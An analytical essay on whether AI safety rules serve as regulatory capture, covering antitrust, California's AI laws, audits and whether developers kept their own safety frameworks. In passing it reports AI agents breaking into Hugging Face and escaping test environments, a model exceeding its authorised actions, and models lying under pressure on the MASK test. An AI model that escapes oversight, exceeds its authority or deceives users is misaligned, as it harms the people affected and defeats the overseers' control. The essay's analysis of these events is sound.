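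| Rule | Cost to the large developer | Cost to the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $10 million for audits | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (25% of revenue) |
| Every developer pays for harm, at 0.5% of revenue | $100 million | $200,000 |
| Only developers with over $500 million in revenue pay for audits | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | Nothing |

If the large developer had to choose between the first two rules, it would save $90 million by choosing audits, while its rival might close. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, makes this argument against Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for audits that September in an essay that did not mention product liability. Mistral co-founder Cédric O made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act when Mistral had about twenty people, warning that a heavy enough burden could put the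 company out of business, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why a government might pass a rule like the first one. Stigler argued that established industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep new competitors out. Suppose a rule is worth $200 million a year to one company and costs each of 100 million customers $2. The company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it was supposed to control. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in forty years.

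This theory only partly fits AI. OpenAI has invested in lobbying, and its global-affairs team grew from three people to thirty-five in eighteen months. But the opponents of these rules are organised too. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most at risk, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford the audits.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule can protect a business without anyone acting in bad faith. Some American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, which the bootleggers had a strong incentive to help keep.

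A coalition of this kind supports outside AI audits. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported them, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A single company can have both motives if its researchers fear a catastrophe and its investors like the barrier to entry.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave access to a group of companies called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic warned that hackers might otherwise use the model for cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences against it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

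Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could break US antitrust law. More than forty companies shared technical information in private and had a tool that others could not get. Google, for example, could repair its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and their browsers might be easier to attack once the model became public. CrowdStrike got access that smaller security firms did not. Singh also thought it was unclear how Anthropic decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

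The safety reason for a limited release is still good. If Anthropic had given the model to everybody at once, attackers would have had it on the same day as the people repairing the software. Most users depend on software from a few large companies, so giving those companies access first helps protect most users. Anthropic later planned to expand the group to about 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. A company trying to protect its partners' head start would have less reason to do that. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but that model's filters restricted hacking, so small firms outside the programme still lacked the capability that mattered most here.

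Sceptics said Anthropic restricted the release because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Anthropic said safety was its only motive, as Lee reports in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. An outsider would have seen the same restricted release in either case.

Singh's complaint does not depend on the motive. She wanted the companies to ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a proposed collaboration. The department could have examined how Anthropic chose the partners, how long their exclusive access would last, and whether they used the model only for repairs. It completed such reviews quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a review need not have delayed the repairs by much.

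### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI development in three steps, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Developers would first accept embedded evaluators. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits, and other governments would eventually join. Under one version of the second step, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass agreed tests before its developer could proceed.

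That step is legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn bare agreements between competitors to restrict output, without weighing their benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that without its ban on competitive bidding, low bids would lead to dangerous work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

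The response was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Gomez objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said real safety work needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for an exemption for the talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google.

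Some of this disagreement arose because people were discussing different activities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 federal policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Warning other companies that models have found a way out of a common type of test environment is much like that, but agreeing to train more slowly is not. Lehane can therefore be right that safety talks need no waiver, and Amodei can be right that a joint slowdown might need one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that covers only sharing information, on matters such as loss of control, biological threats and attempted theft by Chinese companies (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*).

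A slowdown might not enrich the leaders. An ordinary cartel cuts output to raise prices, and it fails if outsiders can increase their own output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down alone, developers four months behind would catch up. The leaders would gain more if a law also held back everyone else. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's statement that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down. That is why Ferguson objected to the combination of the two requests.

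Even then, the effect depends on whether the law limits how capable models can be or how fast they can improve. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and a follower's scores 80. If the law forbids anything above 110, both can reach 110 and the leader loses its advantage. If it lets each company improve by 5 points a year, they reach 120 and 100 after four years, and the gap is still 20 points. Amodei's checkpoints are closer to a limit on capability. Limits on the rate of progress would be better evidence that pacing protects Anthropic.

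### OpenAI and the California bills

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other people's security, and to improve their own security throughout development (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Reporters disagree about how much OpenAI's position had changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed the law. Diario TI's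 *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* finds only a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor asked for consistent rules without naming the bill.

OpenAI's position changed more clearly on 8 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating the first state framework for independent AI audits, according to the blog AI Central. Its writer thinks these remedies serve the companies whose engineering caused the trouble, and that none of them addresses how developers isolate models during tests. The second criticism goes too far, because OpenAI's August request does address part of that problem.

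There are ordinary commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI wants compatible state laws to become the basis of a national standard, and a company that helps write the first law may not have to adapt to the second. A company also gives up little by dropping its opposition a day before the governor signs. OpenAI was already paying for heavier monitoring of its own models. If the law makes rivals pay for monitoring too, being careful puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage, which a company would want whether it was sincere or purely self-interested.

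### Whom the size thresholds cover

The charge is weakest against laws that spare small companies. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, but a start-up that trains below the computing threshold doesn't have to do either.

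OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta carry most of this burden, which is light. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year in June, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, so it takes in that much in about ten minutes. The law does little to protect these companies from small rivals, but it also costs them so little that their support for it is weak evidence of sincerity.

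A federal proposal would cost the largest frontier developers more. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would have required them to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its sponsors later split the draft and moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which would give the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools. OpenAI's Lehane said the company supported the sponsors' framework.

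The draft would also have benefited the leaders by overriding, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. But small developers would have benefited too, perhaps more in proportion to their size, because they can least afford lawyers in every state. People who want stricter state laws would have lost out. One of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

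A threshold can even help small developers win customers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would cover contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. These contractors would have to report on their security if they had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or if they used a model from a company that had. A contractor that had spent less could avoid the paperwork by choosing a smaller developer's model.

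The companies that a threshold covers may change over time. Tech Trenches argues that the computing power needed for a given capability falls so fast that a threshold set for the largest developers will soon reach tiny ones. This is true of a threshold based on capability, but the same trend would let small firms stay under one based on computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A small firm could then build a model as dangerous as the ones California's law was written for and still be far below its threshold. Lawmakers will have to revise either kind of threshold, and whoever advises them will influence which companies are covered.

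Politicians who distrust large companies sometimes propose laws that would burden small ones too. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a long-standing critic of technology monopolies, has proposed requiring every AI company, including those worth less than $1 billion, to obtain a public charter (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Obtaining a charter would be much harder for a start-up than complying with Senate Bill 53.

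### Sincere or self-serving

Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule burdens its supporter more than its rivals. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a computing threshold, and said the government should be able to block a release (The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, 2026). Anthropic would be among the first companies to face such a block. It had also kept calling for regulation while the Trump administration treated it as a drag on American progress. A company that wanted only government favour would probably have stopped.

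A company's position before it had much to protect is also evidence of its motives. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. That counts in his favour, though a founder who expects to lead a market may see early on that rules could keep competitors out. By contrast, a company that supports audits only after its own models have caused a scandal may be protecting its reputation.

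Better evidence would come from offering the company a version of its rule without the commercial advantage. Anthropic could be asked whether it would support audits if the government paid for those of small developers, or if a public body chose the auditors. Sacks has accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and a company that only wants good audits should not mind someone else choosing the auditor. Townhall's point about liability suggests also asking a developer to accept liability for the harm its models cause. If it accepted both audits and liability, it would be hard to accuse it of choosing the cheaper rule.

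Courts can often judge a collaboration without proof that its stated safety reason is a lie. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that when judges weigh a collaboration's benefits and harms, they ask whether it stays close to its legitimate purpose and how it affects competition.

### Open models and competition law

Mistral's remedy is to release the weights. Customers could then leave a developer whose rules they disliked, and researchers could test a model without the developer's permission. A limit like the one on Fable 5 would be hard to impose on people who run their own copies.

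But the people who run their own copies can also remove the safeguards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that such altered models are already widely available. Supporters say these models help security researchers, but she thinks the potential harm outweighs that benefit. A developer also can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If Anthropic finds a hole in a classifier, it can fix the problem for every customer the same evening, while Mistral can only publish a new version and hope people switch. Defenders of open models can answer that closed models delay the danger by only about four months. That may still be enough time to repair a lot of software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

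Competition specialists would also restrict how developers treat the companies that depend on them. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes neutrality rules for model providers, with Anthropic's decision to cut the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude as its case study. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that developers have a conflict of interest when they sell models to start-ups they compete with. Von Thun wants customers to be able to switch systems easily. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify aggressive enforcement, since no company has secured the AI market and the leaders still compete hard.

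A strict neutrality rule could force a developer to serve someone it had good reason to refuse, such as a customer probing for help with a cyberattack. The rule would need a safety exception, which would give developers a reason to call commercial refusals safety decisions. Stronger competition might also increase the pressure to release models before they are ready, which Amodei wants permission to reduce. Von Thun relies on regulation as well as competition. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents, whatever their rivals do.

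## Have developers kept the rules they set for themselves?

Anyone who would leave safety rules to developers must assume that developers mostly keep their promises. People who think the rules exist to protect the developers who wrote them expect those developers to break them, at least when a rule becomes burdensome. About three years of published promises can now be checked, though much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

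### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on the 30 yes-or-no questions they drew from the text. A company got a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. For example, the commitments mention "empowering trust and safety teams", so the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection passed.

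Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 items separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial, but companies passed about half the items, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores are therefore less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

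The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

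The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help members meet voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members are among the largest developers, with plenty of staff to write documentation, and the commitments suit them better, since a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights of its own to protect.

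These figures measure what companies disclosed, not necessarily what they did. Good security that a company keeps secret scores zero, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, even though the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A developer that publishes an excellent access policy and then quietly exempts a research team from it still receives credit for the policy.

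High scores can mislead in other ways too. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

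### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more recent and includes evidence from outside the companies. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of far more powerful systems. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators across these areas, using public documents, journalism and a survey of the companies. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

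| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The reviewers graded companies against absolute standards rather than against their own promises, so a company that fully kept a weak promise could still fail. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before that summer's intrusions into other organisations' systems.

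One finding is directly about promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is an opinion, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the old and new texts, so this finding depends less on the panel's judgment than the grades do.

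The panel's views matter for the grades. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objects that the method penalises developers who release open weights. This is a fair objection to some indicators. One assesses whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which a developer can hardly do once people have downloaded the model. But open weights don't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai, a Chinese company that also releases open-weight models, answered the survey and scored higher than Mistral.

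### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has launched that the company treats as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a model with that rating is released, and the company put some in place. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and built monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

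Those measures protect against people who misuse the model. The framework also requires safeguards in case the model itself deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these extra safeguards only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card released with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy.

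Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The critics have some connection to the Safety Index, since Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, was one of its seven reviewers.

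OpenAI's defence works only if the company has read the rule correctly and the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged both points itself, and it admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It may have intended a narrower rule and drafted it badly, but people who relied on the published text could not have known that. OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025 and could have corrected the wording at any time in the next nine months, before it had a model whose release depended on the answer.

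### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This account comes from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the findings of the Midas Project, the group making the accusation.

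When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that further safety evaluations had also confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short safety and performance document. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users had access to it for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of the older one.

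The group may be right about this, but the argument over which model was running matters less than it seems because Google's rule, as quoted, depends on performance. If the same model reasons much better when it has more time for each problem, that is still a material increase, and the old evaluations don't cover it. But the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% somewhat overstates the change because it compares a mode built for long reasoning with the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline.

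Google's second answer is the better defence. If it ran suitable evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate even though it published nothing. Outsiders can't tell, because Google itself decided that the increase needed more testing, ran the tests and judged the results.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI wrote a much more precise rule. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's explanation was that the model was designed for coding, so the limit did not apply.

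According to Gallagher, the rule had no exception for coding models. The explanation is not absurd, since programmers may care less than other users about how a model handles pressure to lie. But coding models often work for long stretches with little supervision, and a false report that tests have passed can do real damage. If xAI thought coding models were different, it could have included an exception in the framework it had published the week before.

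xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score that Gallagher gives as 49%, just inside the limit. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions. Chance alone could then easily move a score by three points in either direction, so 49% would not show that the model's true rate was below half. Grok Code Fast 1 missed by far too much for chance to explain. A company that wanted some confidence in its limit would require a score several points below it.

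The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its procedures don't connect a breach to a decision about release. They also found that xAI had not defined who makes that decision, so no named person or committee was responsible for stopping Grok Code Fast 1.

### California's lawsuit

No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of these disputes. California's new AI safety law gave OpenAI's framework legal weight a month before the Codex release. But when Nolan asked the state attorney general's office about the allegation, it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office's January 2026 investigation involving xAI concerned sexual images made with Grok, not the limit on lying.

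The state has since pursued OpenAI over different conduct, serving a subpoena on 1 October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and suing on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped.

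OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI took those steps after the attack, so they don't answer the claim about what it was doing before.

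The state brought the case under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. To decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, a court would have to compare them with what the company did, using evidence that OpenAI might otherwise have kept private.

### Rules that developers kept

Companies have also kept some promises. Five of the nine companies in the Safety Index have published and updated safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI safety institute test their models, and Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government. Anthropic also applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

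All of this cost money, but withholding a finished model costs much more. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up revenue because of its own test results, so a company's self-assessment can go against its financial interests.

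It is harder to say whether a published rule led OpenAI to wait. California had opened a formal investigation into the company that month, and a public model that exceeded its instructions could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers. A company that cared only about money might have waited too. OpenAI may also have used good judgement that went beyond its framework. That would be to its credit, but it would be a reason to trust OpenAI's managers, who could decide differently next time, rather than its written rules.

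A better test would be a case in which the framework forbade the release of a model that was otherwise ready to sell, and the developer held it back even though nobody outside would have known about a breach. Such cases may well exist. A team that delays a launch by a month to fix a problem has no particular reason to announce it, whereas a watchdog will publicise an apparent breach. Secret breaches also go uncounted, so three disputed releases don't show how often developers break their rules.

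### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have made similar promises for longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade, the main American chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, but in its early years the programme did not require outside checks, and members that ignored the codes faced no real penalty.

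Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires many plants to report their toxic chemical releases, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for each plant's size and type of chemicals business. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

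This is strong evidence that the codes alone did not make members improve faster than other firms. It does not prove that joining made companies worse, because firms with bad pollution records had more reason to join and may have found improvement harder. King and Lenox thought that without penalties, a programme like this can attract companies that want its reputation without doing the work.

Leading companies in both the chemical and AI industries made joint promises when the public was worried about them, and included no penalty for breaking them. Some differences favour AI developers. There are only a few frontier developers and journalists watch them closely, whereas a medium-sized chemical firm could neglect a code without anyone noticing. Some of the AI developers' promises are also now legally binding.

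But nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers, because it needs a measure of results for companies inside and outside the programme, and no public register records how often each developer's models escape their test environments or help someone build a weapon. Wang and colleagues had to count disclosures instead. If King and Lenox had scored chemical companies on whether they had published a pollution code, the programme's members would probably have come out well ahead, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members did.

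### Broken, rewritten and vague

Outsiders can most easily show that a company broke a rule when the rule contains a date or a number. The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Sixteen months later, the Future of Life Institute could find none from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). xAI met the deadline with a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and took another six months to publish a fuller version. Its release of Grok Code Fast 1 also looks like a clear breach, unless the framework contained an exception that xAI's critics have missed.

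The four companies that weakened their promises to pause did so before those promises applied, so they did not break them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a reason to prefer openly changing a strict rule to keeping it on paper and running weaker tests. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but if a developer did, outsiders would see no violation.

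The closer a rule change comes to the decision it affects, the more it looks like an exemption for one product. Anthropic says the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen when it narrowed its promise to pause. OpenAI published its interpretation of the Codex rule together with the model that relied on it. Only a week after publishing its limit, xAI decided that the limit did not cover its next model.

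A company can also keep a demanding voluntary policy but make a different document the one it is legally bound to follow. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding protections tied to them. Anthropic could comply fully with the framework and still depart from the detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

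Google's rule on evaluations is vague, because the words "meaningful" and "material" leave the company to decide when the rule applies. OpenAI's rule is harder to classify, because its critics think the text was clear and OpenAI does not. OpenAI's leadership can also override the advisory group that interprets the company's framework. The Safety Index's reviewers found that few frameworks set numerical thresholds. Of the companies in the three disputes, xAI received the lowest grade for its framework, but it is the only one that specified a number, so outsiders can say that it exceeded its limit by 21.9 percentage points.

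## Do people judge fairly when they have a stake in the result?

Several of the disputes over developers' promises depended on how a company interpreted its own rule. OpenAI decided that one requirement did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI decided that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such decisions were reasoned fairly. Psychologists and economists have studied the same problem in settings where they could check the answers.

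### Tossing a coin for the better task

Batson and colleagues (1997) ran three small studies, reported in *In a Very Different Voice*, with 80 female undergraduates. They asked each student to assign two tasks, one with rewards and one dull, between herself and another participant. The students didn't know that the other participant was fictitious. In the first study, the researchers said nothing about morality, and 16 of 20 students gave themselves the task with rewards.

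The researchers then let students toss a coin to decide. Ten of the 20 did. Nine of the ten who didn't toss the coin gave themselves the better task, and so did nine of the ten who tossed it. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of nine or more favourable results is only about 1%. Some students presumably tossed again, or decided what heads meant after seeing the result.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tested that explanation in *Moral Hypocrisy* by labelling the coin clearly, but the results were still unfair. They became fair when the researchers made participants more self-aware, which led them to compare their behaviour with their own standards. But when participants had not had moral standards in mind beforehand, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally.

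Later work supports the basic finding. In a follow-up also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) found no support for the idea that people falsified the toss merely because social standards were not prominent enough. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 people, using a game in which one player decides how to split money with another. Players would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew what they were doing and wanted to look fair to others. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* questions whether this is hypocrisy, since one of the two people has to get the worse task and some self-interest may be legitimate.

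Replications elsewhere in this field have had mixed results. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* tested a 2007 finding that people forgive wrongdoing more readily in members of their own group, and did not reproduce it in two experiments with about 600 people each. The coin studies tested a different claim, so this failure does not count directly against them, but it is a reason to be careful with small experiments on the subject.

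The threat of exposure would do less to deter people who bend a procedure without realizing it. A developer that knowingly chooses a lenient test might stop if it expected someone to find out, but one that sincerely thinks the lenient test is the right one would think it had nothing to hide.

### Advisers who come to believe their clients

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on people who had sincere reasons to be accurate. The first involved 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company, and half by an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

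The difference is modest, and nobody's money was at stake. But these auditors had more reason than most to guard against bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 students and members of the public and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first commented on their clients' valuations. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's true value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had set.

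At that point the advisers gained nothing by supporting their clients, but the sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers' average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure, but they thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000. In the third experiment, which replicated the main result, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

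Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own biased estimates, because advisers who were only pretending would have stopped once they were paid to be accurate. But three dollars may not have been enough to make them try much harder, and an adviser who repeated the number she already had in mind would have made the same mistake. Under either explanation, the estimate is just as wrong for anyone relying on it.

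Advisers who earned more when their clients did well, or who hoped for future business, were not significantly more biased in private than those on a flat fee, although the researchers had expected money to make the bias worse. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. They do show that people on a flat fee were still biased. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher at an AI company might come to share her employer's view of a model even if she owned no company stock and her salary did not depend on the model's release.

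*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction and argues that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Heavier penalties for fraud do little to prevent mistakes that people do not know they are making.

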